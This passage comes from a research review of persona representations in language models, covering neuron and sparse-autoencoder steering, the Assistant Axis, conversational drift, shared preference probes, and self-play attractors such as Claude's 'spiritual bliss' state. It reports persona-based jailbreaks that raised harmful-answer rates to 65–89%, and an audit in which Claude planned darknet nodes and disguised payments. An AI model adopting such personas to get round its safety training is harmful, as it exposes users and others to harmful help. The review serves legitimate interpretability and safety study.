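Cintas and colleagues also identified which of the 4,096 activations in that layer responded distinctively to each persona. All five ethical theories shared 17.6% of the activations, even though they include views as different as utilitarianism and moral nihilism. The political views shared 9.4% and the personality traits 7.6%. At most 1.4% of the activations were unique to any one ethical theory, compared with between 2.1% and 5.5% for each political view. Political views therefore look more distinct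 from one another than ethical theories.

The method distinguished the three topics well, but it reliably distinguished only four of the 14 personas from others on the same topic. Personas may form broad families whose members overlap. But because the models were only reading the statements, the method may instead have detected that statements about ethics and politics use different words.

Xu and colleagues found that distances in the middle layers best predicted how a model would behave in character. Cintas and colleagues used a different criterion, looking for the layer that best separated two sets of statements.

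### Why the dimension counts disagree

| Source | What it counts | Personas | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | components that explain 70% of the variance | 275 roles | 4–19 |
| Xu and colleagues | intrinsic dimension | about 2,000 | 15–23 |
| Sun and colleagues | classifier directions before gains level off | 30 | 10–20 |
| *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* | directions removed before a classifier fails | one at a time | 18–36 |

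The estimator and the threshold can change the number of dimensions found in the same data. Suppose seven components explain 50%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 5% of the variance. Reaching 70% takes two components and reaching 90% takes five, while the participation ratio is about 3.2. Xu and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of 15 to 23 for their activations, but needed 200 to 500 principal components to keep 99% of the variance.

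The list of personas also limits the result. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for eight styles of reasoning, such as planner and verifier. The participation ratio ranged from 1.85 to 3.74 across models, and with eight vectors it could not have exceeded 8. The choice of layer probably matters less, since the estimates of Xu and colleagues changed by at most two dimensions between layers 12 and 20 in every model.

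Comparisons are more informative when they use the same list and the same estimator. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) keeps both fixed and reports a lower participation ratio in a model fine-tuned on insecure code.

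## Searching a model's components without a list of personas

The maps of activations all started from lists of characters, so some researchers have looked for unlisted characters by changing the model's components one at a time. They observe which character the model responds as after each change, without deciding in advance what the change should do. They have tried this with single neurons, sparse autoencoder features, and small add-on modules trained to change the model's behaviour, no matter how.

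### Pushing one neuron at a time

A neuron in a language model computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result back to the stream. The website *Neuron Persona Library*, which went online in October 2026, covers all 442,368 such neurons in the chat model Qwen3-8B, 12,288 in each of 36 layers. Its makers pushed each neuron up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?" A push changes the activation h at the neuron's layer to

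h ± α · r · w / ‖w‖

where w is the neuron's fixed vector, r is the median length of activations at that layer for this prompt, and α sets the strength. This is ordinary steering, but the vectors come from the model's own weights, so nobody has to choose a trait first.

The search used large pushes, starting at α = 1.25, which adds a vector a quarter longer than a typical activation. If the reply was incoherent, the search retried at 1.0, 0.75 and finally 0.5, and kept the strongest push that gave a coherent reply. Testing the 884,736 combinations of neuron and direction took 1,891,603 replies. Since each combination allowed at most three retries, more than a third must have needed at least one.

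Without a push, the model answers that it is Qwen, a large language model from Alibaba Cloud. With a push, it said it was someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 cases, or 3.9%. Pushing up neuron 271 in layer 7, for example, gives "I am a smallpox virus." Besides normal answers, the other 96% include 35,074 off-topic replies and some from an altered Assistant.

Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, assigned these labels, and no human has checked them. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies also change when the same prompt runs in a different batch. Clear personas are more robust. Of the 580 that were rerun in three batch layouts, 536 (92%) appeared again. Less distinct personas among the 34,220 may be less reliable.

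A bigger problem is that the library relies on a single question, "Who are you?" That question calls for a noun, and a push towards words about smallpox could supply one without changing anything else about the model's behaviour. Asking about the neighbour's lost wallet under the same push would help to show which replies come from a character and which only use a word the push made more likely.

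### Whether the replies fall into a few types

If many unrelated neurons led to the same few characters, those characters would be candidate archetypes. The library can display one reply per name, but it does not count distinct types. Counting names would overstate the variety, because a pirate and a buccaneer are much the same character.

Any count would also need a comparison with chance. If the 34,220 replies fell independently into 200 equally likely types, each type would get about 171 replies, with a standard deviation of 13, so a type with 1,000 replies would clearly stand out.

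The replies aren't independent, however, because neurons with similar vectors will tend to produce the same character. This can happen even when the neurons are in different layers, since *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If the neurons behind the replies came in groups of ten near-copies, the standard deviation would be about 41. The types would not be equally likely either, since training text contains far more self-introductions by doctors than by viruses.

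A better control would push the model along random vectors of the same length and count the characters that appear. If neurons produced ghosts much more often than random vectors did, particular neurons would probably represent ghosts. If random vectors produced ghosts just as often, the model would tend to become a ghost under almost any disturbance, which is closer to the convergence test for an attractor. The same control would also help interpret *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Benjamin Breen's similar search of a model trained only on text from before 1931.

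### Whether neurons are sensible units

A few years ago, many researchers would have doubted that searching a model neuron by neuron could work. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

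Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. The audits are preliminary, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. One neuron, for example, responds most strongly to the Titanic and weakly to subjects such as other voyages and steam engines. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, also found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single or dominant role, though some have several unrelated ones.

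Shone and Dunlap's evidence, from work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, is more relevant to the persona search. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name John. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they report that neurons' vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do.

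The vectors in the library are therefore probably meaningful. But Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", and the library's method bypasses the gate. It adds the vector to a conversation where the neuron might never be active, probably at a far greater strength than the neuron ever reaches.

A neuron with one clear job may also be the wrong unit for a persona. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. The number was about 31,000 in the smallest Qwen3 model tested and 187,000 in the largest, which has 14 billion weights. If a model needs that many neurons to predict one token, some personas probably depend on several neurons, and a search that pushes one neuron at a time would miss them.

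### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here x is the activation, each d is a direction, and each a is its strength, which is never negative. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers call a direction together with its strength a feature. Training an autoencoder requires no labels, so a feature has no name until somebody checks where it is active or steers with it. OpenAI researchers used an autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature linked to emergent misalignment.

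*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare the Assistant with other characters in Gemma 3 4B. It applied ready-made autoencoders, each with about 65,000 features, to layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34. The data had three settings. In the Assistant setting, users wrote emotional messages to the default model. In the Roleplay setting, a system prompt made the model a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. In the Story setting, the model wrote a story about a character who felt some emotion.

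The team recorded features at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I", where they expected information about the speaker to collect. A feature had to pass three filters:

1. It was active in at least 40% of samples, or 60% for the pronouns.
2. Its activity was not spread evenly over the Assistant, the four roles and Story.
3. It stayed active when the researchers reworded the prompt, for example with "Respond as" in place of "You are". (They did not apply this filter to the pronouns.)

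They then steered with each remaining feature, in both directions, on 12 prompts that covered the three settings. They ran each prompt three times in each direction, which gave 72 outputs per feature. An LLM judge compared these with 36 unsteered outputs and described what had changed. Each of the six combinations of setting and direction had 12 outputs, and the team kept a feature only if its effect appeared in at least 10 of the 12 in two or more combinations. This reduced the number of features from 11,755 to 108 at layer 9, from 31,357 to 225 at layer 17, and from 26,364 to 196 at layer 22.

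The filters make the search depend on a list of personas again. A feature for pirates would rarely be active for a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog, so it would probably fail the first filter. The study can break known characters into features but can't discover unknown characters. A search for unknown personas would have to steer with all 65,000 features at a layer, much as the *Neuron Persona Library* does with neurons.

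### What role-played characters share with the Assistant

Danilov and colleagues counted a feature as present in a setting if its share of activity there was at least half its largest share in any setting. They compared the Assistant with the individual roles in the same way.

| Number of features | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept after all filters | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Present in both Assistant and Roleplay | 30 | 44 | 24 |
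| Present in both Assistant and Story | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Present for the Assistant and all four roles | 24 | 20 | 9 |

Steering with 15 of the features made other characters more like the Assistant. Some of these features replaced the character with an Assistant that described how it would play the part, while others only added a habit, such as offering help. One feature at layer 17, which makes the model comfort the user, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each role. In Story, all but one of the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples. The team concludes that role-played characters keep a core of the Assistant that characters in stories lack.

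The difference could also come from the situations. Two-thirds of the user messages in Roleplay were identical to those in the Assistant setting, and only the system prompt differed. In Story, the user asked for a story, so there was nobody to comfort. A fairer comparison would have an upset user ask for the story, or have one character in it confide in another.

Comforting people may not be specific to the Assistant either. A kind English teacher does it too, and the base model had presumably learned about such teachers before any Assistant existed. None of the four roles is hostile, and a con artist or a bully would be a harder test of whether the Assistant's habits persist.

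As a comparison with chance, the team also steered with 50 random directions at each of the three layers. Of these, 36, 30 and 20 passed the same steering test, so passing it is weak evidence that a feature is meaningful. However, 69% to 85% of the random directions that passed had no consistent effect across settings, and none made characters more like the Assistant. Among the selected features, 21% to 26% had no consistent effect.

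That last result is not decisive, because few of the selected features had the effect either. At layer 9, 8 of 108 did. If random directions were equally likely to have the effect, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the 36 would show it. At the two deeper layers, 7 of 421 features had the effect, so the same assumption gives about a 42% chance that none of the 50 random directions would. The control therefore gives some support to the Assistant features at layer 9 and very little to those at the two deeper layers.

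Two other features at layer 9 were associated with vivid, in-character writing, which Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. The one with the stronger effect was active in 4.3% of Assistant samples, 45% of teacher samples, and at least 97.5% of samples for the other roles and Story. Steering against this feature restored the Assistant's usual style. In the Assistant setting, it was most often active when users expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%). In a small pilot with longer emotional conversations and no request to play a role, Gemma entered this mode in its first reply, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns.

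### Searching by training

Another approach is to train a model to change without specifying what it should become. One researcher did this 20 times with Qwen1.5-14B, each time adding a small module of extra weights to each of the model's 48 layers. The training objective rewarded predictions that differed from the original model's. That alone led to gibberish, because a model can easily differ by spreading probability over every token, so the objective also rewarded confident predictions. The prompts, with themes such as "Drunk Friends at 3 AM", discouraged Assistant-like answers.

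The researcher then tested whether each change amounted to a single direction. They subtracted the original model's average activations from the changed model's and used the resulting vector to steer the original model. Gemini 2.5 Flash described how the trained modules and the vector each changed the answers to 96 new prompts. The score was the similarity between the two sets of descriptions.

Scores ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86, and the researcher counted the directions from the top five runs as steerable and interpretable. Three were clean directions for asking follow-up questions, preaching and showing empathy. Another added a third character to the conversation and, when reversed, made the text poetic. The remaining one made the model mention more often that it was an AI.

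The score is a weak guide to success. One run made the model rude almost everywhere and scored 0.80, but its vector did not reproduce the rudeness. Descriptions written by the same language model may also sound alike regardless of what they describe. Comparing the modules from one run with the vector from another would show how high the score gets by chance. The clean results are also traits rather than whole characters. The rude model was arguably closer to a persona, and a single direction could not capture it.

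Training the same model repeatedly can also test whether it converges on one persona. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times from the same start, on the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. The resulting models were very different. Some claimed human-like feelings, one was a "Party loyalist", and another produced hyphenated word salad. Zhong calls this a toy project, and some of the variation comes from using two wordings of the reward question. Still, the results give no sign that all runs converge on one persona.

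### Personas a push can trigger and personas a model favours

A component search shows which characters a push can trigger, but a model may never become them without one. Similarly, if x is repeatedly replaced by x²(3 − 2x), someone can set x to 0.3, but the next steps take it towards 0. The model might likewise leave the smallpox virus character once the push stopped. That push was at least half the length of a typical activation vector, and the library doesn't show what the model would say afterwards.

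The strength of the push needed to bring out a persona could be one measure of privilege, since personas that need a weaker push are easier to reach. A researcher could start with a very weak push and increase it until the model's answer changed character. The library's existing data can't provide this measure, because its search started at the strongest setting and stopped at the first coherent reply.

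To test whether a persona lasts, the researcher could stop the push after one reply, replace that reply with bland text while keeping its stored activations, and continue with neutral questions.

The feature for immersive writing was also active in some unsteered Assistant conversations, so the model sometimes enters that state by itself. But the 4.3% rate comes from messages written to express strong emotions, and the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

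## Whether the Assistant is a privileged persona

The Assistant is the obvious candidate for a privileged attractor, and the case for it has four premises:

1. A chat model shows the Assistant when nobody asks for another persona.
2. The Assistant lies at one end of the main direction along which personas vary.
3. Moving a model's activations along that direction changes which persona appears.
4. The model keeps to the Assistant during a conversation, or returns to it after a disturbance.

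Only the last premise describes an attractor. The others could all be true of a model that goes wherever its user leads.

Few dispute that the Assistant is the default persona, since developers train for it, but how well it holds depends on the request. When a prompt tells Qwen 3 32B to be a debugger and a user asks its name, it still answers that it is Qwen, a large language model. Lu and colleagues also tried 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The prompts assigned personas likely to go along with harmful requests. The three models they tested gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time with the jailbreaks, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the questions alone.

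The Assistant is at one end of the main direction for the list of 275 roles, but not for every list. Its position also doesn't show where a model would move next, so the other two premises matter more.

### What steering brings out

To test whether the Assistant Axis influences the persona, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to its Assistant end, which models usually play while still calling themselves an AI. They combined four system prompts per role with five questions, including "Who are you?" and "Are you role-playing?", for 1,000 combinations in total. They steered the models along the axis at a middle layer and at every token, and an LLM judge sorted the answers by who seemed to be speaking.

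Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to fully adopt an assigned role as their identity. Qwen mostly produced invented people, such as "Alex Carter, a seasoned software developer" for the debugger role and an economist born in São Paulo. Gemma 2 27B more often produced nonhuman identities, many with software-like names. Llama 3.3 70B left the Assistant persona most readily, and its identities were evenly split between human and nonhuman.

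Steering towards the Assistant made the persona jailbreaks much less effective. In most cases the models still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. The axis therefore influences behaviour. It seems to control how strongly a model keeps to the Assistant persona, while the prompt and the model determine what replaces it.

### The mystical style under strong steering

Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to theatrical, mystical prose, and Qwen did too when steering was extreme. Playing a judge, Gemma introduced itself as "the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". Many different roles sounded alike, so the mystical voice could be a second attractor. It could also mean that steering had pushed the activations outside their normal range.

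*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that training concentrates activations in a limited region and that a model's abilities decline as steering pushes them out of it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which stronger steering brings out more of the intended concept but makes the text less fluent. The judge had a separate category for nonsense, so the mystical answers were at least coherent. But activations could leave their normal range well before the text becomes incoherent.

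The way the vector is built may be a simpler explanation. Steering away from the Assistant adds the average of the role-played characters, and the roles far from the Assistant include prophets, bards and ghosts. When Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the Assistant, both models completed phrases such as "My purpose is to" with religious or spiritual purposes significantly less often. Steering hard in the opposite direction may well produce spiritual language.

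The published examples also resemble each other more in style than in character. As a judge, Gemma still talks about the law, and as a statistician it calls itself "a devotee of the statistical gospel".

The researchers steered at every token, so the mystical voice appeared under a constant push, which can create a resting point that a system doesn't have on its own. For example, a number that is halved at each step approaches 0 from any starting value. If someone also adds 3 at each step, it approaches 6 instead. Once they stop adding 3, it falls from 6 to 3, 1.5, 0.75 and on towards 0. To test for a second attractor, researchers would have to stop steering after a mystical answer and see whether the voice persists when the subject changes.

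They could test the other explanation by keeping the steered activations within their normal range. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a way to do this by moving activations along a surface fitted to ordinary ones. On simple tasks, such as finding the day four days after Monday, this changed the answers smoothly and in order, while steering in a straight line produced unnatural behaviour between the starting and final answers. If the mystical voice disappeared under this kind of steering, it would probably be a by-product of steering too strongly.

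### Drift during conversations

Lu and colleagues also studied how the models' personas change without steering. They had each of the three models converse with a simulated user, played by Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5, about coding, writing, therapy-like topics and the philosophy of AI. For each of these four domains, they wrote five user backgrounds with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models had no system prompt.

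The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. They moved far towards the other end of the axis in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of their own nature. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

They then looked for what determines a model's position on the axis. For each model, they embedded about 15,000 user messages and used regression to predict the position of the model's next answer. The predictions explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the model's previous answer. Practical tasks, technical questions and requests for edits kept models near the Assistant. Models moved away when users pressed them about their inner workings,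 asked what their experience was like, requested a particular literary voice or confided that they were distressed.

If the Assistant had a strong pull that depended on the model's past state, the same message would have different effects from different starting positions. A model deep in the Assistant's basin would stay there after one emotional message, and a model that had already left would need several practical requests to come back. The latest message alone would then predict the model's position poorly. The high R² suggests that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message.

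The figure of 0.10 is harder to interpret. Consider a model with no memory, whose position depends only on the latest message and on chance. Suppose messages explain a share R of the variance in position, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of r. The latest message then explains this share of the variance in the change:

R(1 − r)² / (2(1 − Rr))

With R = 0.65, the result is 0.33 if successive messages are unrelated and 0.10 if the correlation between them, r, is 0.55. Users who keep to one subject could easily produce such a correlation, so the low figure is consistent with a model without memory. It is also consistent with a model that returns to the Assistant by itself, because the change would then depend mainly on how far the model was from the Assistant.

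The high R² for position may also partly reflect the earlier conversation rather than the effect of the message itself. The regression pooled all four domains, and a message about grief probably comes from a conversation in which the model has already drifted. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the message depends on the conversation before it.

### The same question after different histories

Researchers can separate the effect of a message from that of the history before it by giving a model the same message after different histories. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with real coding sessions in *ContextEcho*. They copied a session at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language?" They also asked the question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant-like).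 In a session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real conversation than after the filler.

History therefore matters even in coding, where Lu and colleagues had found the Assistant stable. Across 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards, and shuffled or unrelated sessions produced similar shifts, so it doesn't look like gradual movement out of a basin. Models also continued to identify themselves correctly when asked. The main change was that they stated preferences they would otherwise have denied having. The scoring guide counts this as drift, but a model could state a preference, such as a favourite programming language, and still be in the Assistant persona.

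The size of the effect depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, five judges disagreed even about the direction of the average shift. An extension in September 2026 found large differences between newer models. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, Fable 5.1 by less, and GPT-6 hardly at all.

### Whether models return to the Assistant

Lu and colleagues describe one conversation in which a model returned to the Assistant persona. A jailbreak made Qwen play an information broker who helps with insider trading. The user then asked for ordinary explanations and advice, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen's position gradually moved back into the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence of "an Assistant attractor". But practical questions bring out the Assistant anyway, so the user's questions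 may have pushed the model back without any attractor.

Fraile Navarro's experiments with Paul, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, come closer to a return test. When the software stopped resending the system prompt and the agent then received one or more automated status checks, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in some way, compared with none of the 20 sessions that kept the prompt. In many of the sessions that went wrong, the agent treated Paul as somebody else. Fifteen checks had no greater effect than one. When asked who they were, agents that had lost the Paul persona typically said they were Claude.

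This would be expected if the Assistant were an attractor and the prompt had been keeping the model away from it. However, the software still sent more than 27,000 characters of its own instructions, which may have favoured Claude. Having those instructions name another character, such as Ruth, would help separate the two explanations. If the agents then became Ruth, the instructions would matter more than the trained default.

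The history also mattered. None of 20 agents treated Paul as somebody else when the last exchange before the prompt disappeared had been a rich conversation with a person rather than a status check. So a conversation can maintain a persona other than the Assistant, at least for a short time.

A better return test would start with two groups of conversations, one that had moved the model away from the Assistant and one that had not. Both would then receive the same series of neutral messages, chosen because they normally produce answers near the middle of the axis. If the two groups immediately gave equally Assistant-like answers, the earlier state would have no lasting effect. If the difference shrank over several turns and both groups ended near the Assistant, that would be good evidence of a pull. To check whether the pull is specific to the Assistant, the same test should then be run on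 a model prompted to act as a librarian and briefly pushed towards the Assistant.

Researchers can also remove the user. Ko and Geiping discuss the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into the mode training reinforced most.

### The user as another persona

A language model computes probabilities for the tokens in both the user's and the Assistant's turns of a chat transcript. Chat software normally stops the model at the end of the Assistant's turn and waits for a person to type. Without that stop, the model could also write the next user message, and the user it invented, perhaps a software engineer with a broken script, would be a persona too. If the model predicts both kinds of turn in the same way, it isn't clear why the Assistant's perspective should be the model's own.

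Post-training may make the Assistant a privileged persona, because it usually trains only the Assistant's turns and often rewards results as well as likely text. This asymmetry could spread the Assistant's habits into user text or make the model worse at writing as anyone else. It could also lead the model to start preparing the Assistant's answer while it is still reading the user's message.

One researcher looked for such effects by having two models continue unfinished user messages. Qwen 3 32B could still write as a user. It continued one message in the same broken English, slightly tidied, and it continued a dangerous message more readily than it would have as the Assistant. But phrases from its reasoning style, such as "hmm", also appeared in the user's text. Gemma 4 31B mostly repeated a single word or switched to answering as the Assistant. The trials were informal, and Gemma's failures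 could mean only that it has lost the ability to write as a user. In that case the Assistant would dominate because the model had become worse at writing as other personas, even without any pull towards the Assistant.

Anthropic researchers gave a post-trained model a message from a user who had taken a dangerous dose of Tylenol and whose pain was now gone. Partway through the message, the model's activations already favoured words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the base model's activations at the same position favoured words such as "pain" and "now". Post-training had apparently taught the model to prepare for the Assistant's reply while still processing the user's message. The coin-flip test, in which Claude's apparent preference between two tasks affected a line that belonged to the user, supports the same conclusion.

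### One preference direction for many personas

A stronger claim is that the Assistant underlies every character a model plays. Danilov and colleagues found that role-played characters keep many of the Assistant's features in both a Llama model and Gemma. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether characters also share preferences.

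They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and gave each task a score that reflected how readily the model chose it. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the score from the model's activations:

predicted score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation at the end of the user's message, b is a constant, and w is a direction that the researchers call the preference vector. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at about 0.87.

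The team next prompted the model to play six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel character named Damien Kross. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, it should predict another persona's choices no better than the Assistant's own scores do. The Assistant's scores correlated with the cruel persona's at −0.15. But when the team applied the probe, still trained only on the Assistant, to the cruel persona's activations, the probe's predictions correlated with that persona's scores at 0.24. This correlation is positive but explains only about 6% of the variance. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the other personas, and all 42 combinations of training persona and tested persona beat the corresponding baseline.

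Steering supports the idea that personas share machinery. The researchers added the Assistant's preference vector to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. On average, personas chose a task about 5% of the time when steered strongly against it, and about 95% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. Steering could even make the cruel persona choose helpful tasks. So the vector seems to represent something like "this task is good" for whichever character is speaking.

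That result doesn't mean the Assistant is dominant. The probes' predictions leaned towards the preferences of the persona they were trained on, whereas they should always lean towards the Assistant's if other personas were masks over it. Across the 30 combinations that did not involve the Assistant, Gilg and colleagues removed the part of the predictions that the tested persona's own preferences could explain. The remainder correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's preferences and at 0.29 with the Assistant's. When they also removed the influence of the training persona, the Assistant ranked second, behind the mathematician and roughly level with two others. They conclude that "the Assistant is not a special attractor", although by "attractor" they mean a common component of preferences, not a state that conversations reach.

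It is uncertain how much of the preference representation personas share. The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described it as "largely shared across personas", while the current preprint claims only that some preference information transfers. In Qwen 3.5 122B, steering with the vector didn't have the same effect. Probes also failed to transfer between that model's Assistant and a version fine-tuned into a sadist, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. They did transfer to all 11 fine-tuned characters tested in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Gilg and colleagues suggest that small models may have to use the same mechanisms across personas, while larger ones can keep them separate.

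All the personas in the study made their choices in the Assistant's turn, so the results don't show whether the model represents the user's preferences in the same way. Researchers could test this with conversations in which the user chooses between two tasks. If the preference vector tracked the user's preferences as well as it tracks the cruel persona's, that would suggest the model represents the user and the Assistant more similarly than we would expect from post-training.

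## Where conversations end up when models talk to themselves

Researchers use self-play to test whether a model's conversations converge. Two copies of the model talk to each other, and each receives the other's replies as if a user had typed them. After the opening prompt, every message comes from the same model, so no separate user, real or simulated, influences where the conversation goes. If conversations that open differently still end alike, the model is more likely to be the cause.

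However, the other copy presumably favours the model's own habits, so it is not a neutral partner. Developers also train chat models to help people who need something, but in self-play neither copy needs anything. In one conversation between two copies of GPT-5.2, each kept asking for the other's profession so it could tailor a career plan, until one replied that it had no job.

### Spiritual bliss in Claude Opus 4

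The best-known result comes from the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained for it. Ko and Geiping apply the 90% figure to the whole sequence, but the system card gives it only for the early discussions of consciousness or existence.

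Word counts from 200 of these conversations show how similar their vocabulary was. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Emoji use varied more. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of the conversations, but one conversation contained it 2,725 times.

Prompts that invite a model to talk about anything are a narrow set of starting points, but Anthropic also saw the spiritual bliss state in automated audits, which gave Claude specific tasks or roles, including harmful ones. About 13% of these audits reached it within 50 turns. In one meant to elicit dangerous behaviour, Claude began by planning darknet nodes and ways to disguise cryptocurrency payments, and ended with phrases from Zen Buddhism. Anthropic had seen no other comparable state, so the 13% is evidence that conversations converge on this one from distant starting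 points. Most such conversations probably lie outside the basin, though, or take longer than 50 turns to reach it.

In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish added some informal evidence. They said that two copies of Claude discussing some other subject would reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion and then move on to bliss. Bowman had also written prompts meant to produce the apocalyptic prophecies familiar from online experiments with Claude, but he got almost none, and bliss kept appearing instead. But prompts that steered the conversation firmly elsewhere did prevent bliss.

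### How a small bias could grow

The usual explanation comes from Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, which describes Claude as "kind of a hippie". Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and a character like that is slightly inclined to bring up consciousness and bliss. When two copies talk, each responds to the other's mentions of these topics and adds its own.

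A small bias can grow quickly this way. If every reply were 10% warmer than the message it answered, warmth would increase about seventeenfold over 30 replies (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17). With replies 10% cooler instead, only about 4% of it would remain. Two models whose single replies look almost the same could therefore end their conversations in opposite states, and a small change in training could change where a model's conversations end up.

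But growth along one dimension doesn't explain the phases. An interviewer pointed out to Bowman and Fish that a self-reinforcing process should become more and more manic, whereas these conversations wind down. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation fails. If the copies were reinforcing philosophical talk, they should produce ever deeper philosophy, yet they move on to mania and then to near-silence. He was also surprised that this tendency so consistently dominated Claude's others.

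The set-up may cause the last phase. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they typically stopped before the spiritual content, the emoji and the silence. Without that option, the copies must produce a message every turn even when they have nothing left to say, and an emoji or a blank line is an easy way to do it. The silence might therefore come from having no way to end the conversation, though amplification might still explain the warmth.

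### Other models, other endings

In February 2026, a researcher ran a similar test on several models. Each model had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and talked to a copy of itself for 30 turns, starting from one of five openings, such as "Let's have an open conversation. Explore freely." The endings differed between models, but each model's endings were roughly consistent across openings. GPT-5.2 designed protocols, plans and checklists, and kept revising them. Grok's conversations turned into exuberant word salad. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 examined their own honesty and self-awareness, agreed that they had finished, and exchanged blank messages. The researcher thought Opus 4.5 got less stuck than the others.

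All five openings were versions of the same invitation, so comparing them showed little more than the effect of rewording. A few other trials began differently. When the researcher asked GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, the copies began with ordinary advice and moved on to why one gym's grades are harder than another's. They then drafted a one-line reply for settling such arguments, and ended by sending "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale" back and forth. In another trial, one copy of Grok played a user with a spreadsheet problem. The conversation still escalated in much the same manner as before, mostly in capital letters, but the subjects were now fantasy football, video games and beer.

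The researcher also tried to block GPT-5.2's usual ending with a system prompt that asked for natural conversation and listed nine rules against frameworks, version numbers, decision trees, structured data and similar habits. The copies began by discussing why busy days can feel unsatisfying. By turn 22, one was asking the other to pick two words from fixed lists so that it could prescribe a ten-minute task, and the last message was a procedure for writing one rough paragraph. In three runs that combined these rules with the climbing prompt, the conversations stayed on climbing but became detailed analyses of how one slip of the foot leads to the next.

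This is stronger evidence than the five openings, because the instructions opposed GPT-5.2's habits throughout. Still, instructions of any kind may lose influence as a conversation gets longer, and these rules named the habits, which kept them in the prompt. A better test would assign the model an unrelated manner, such as that of a gossip columnist or a sleepy child, and see what replaces it as it fades. If checklists appeared every time, GPT-5.2 would have a pull towards them.

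### OLMo's training checkpoints

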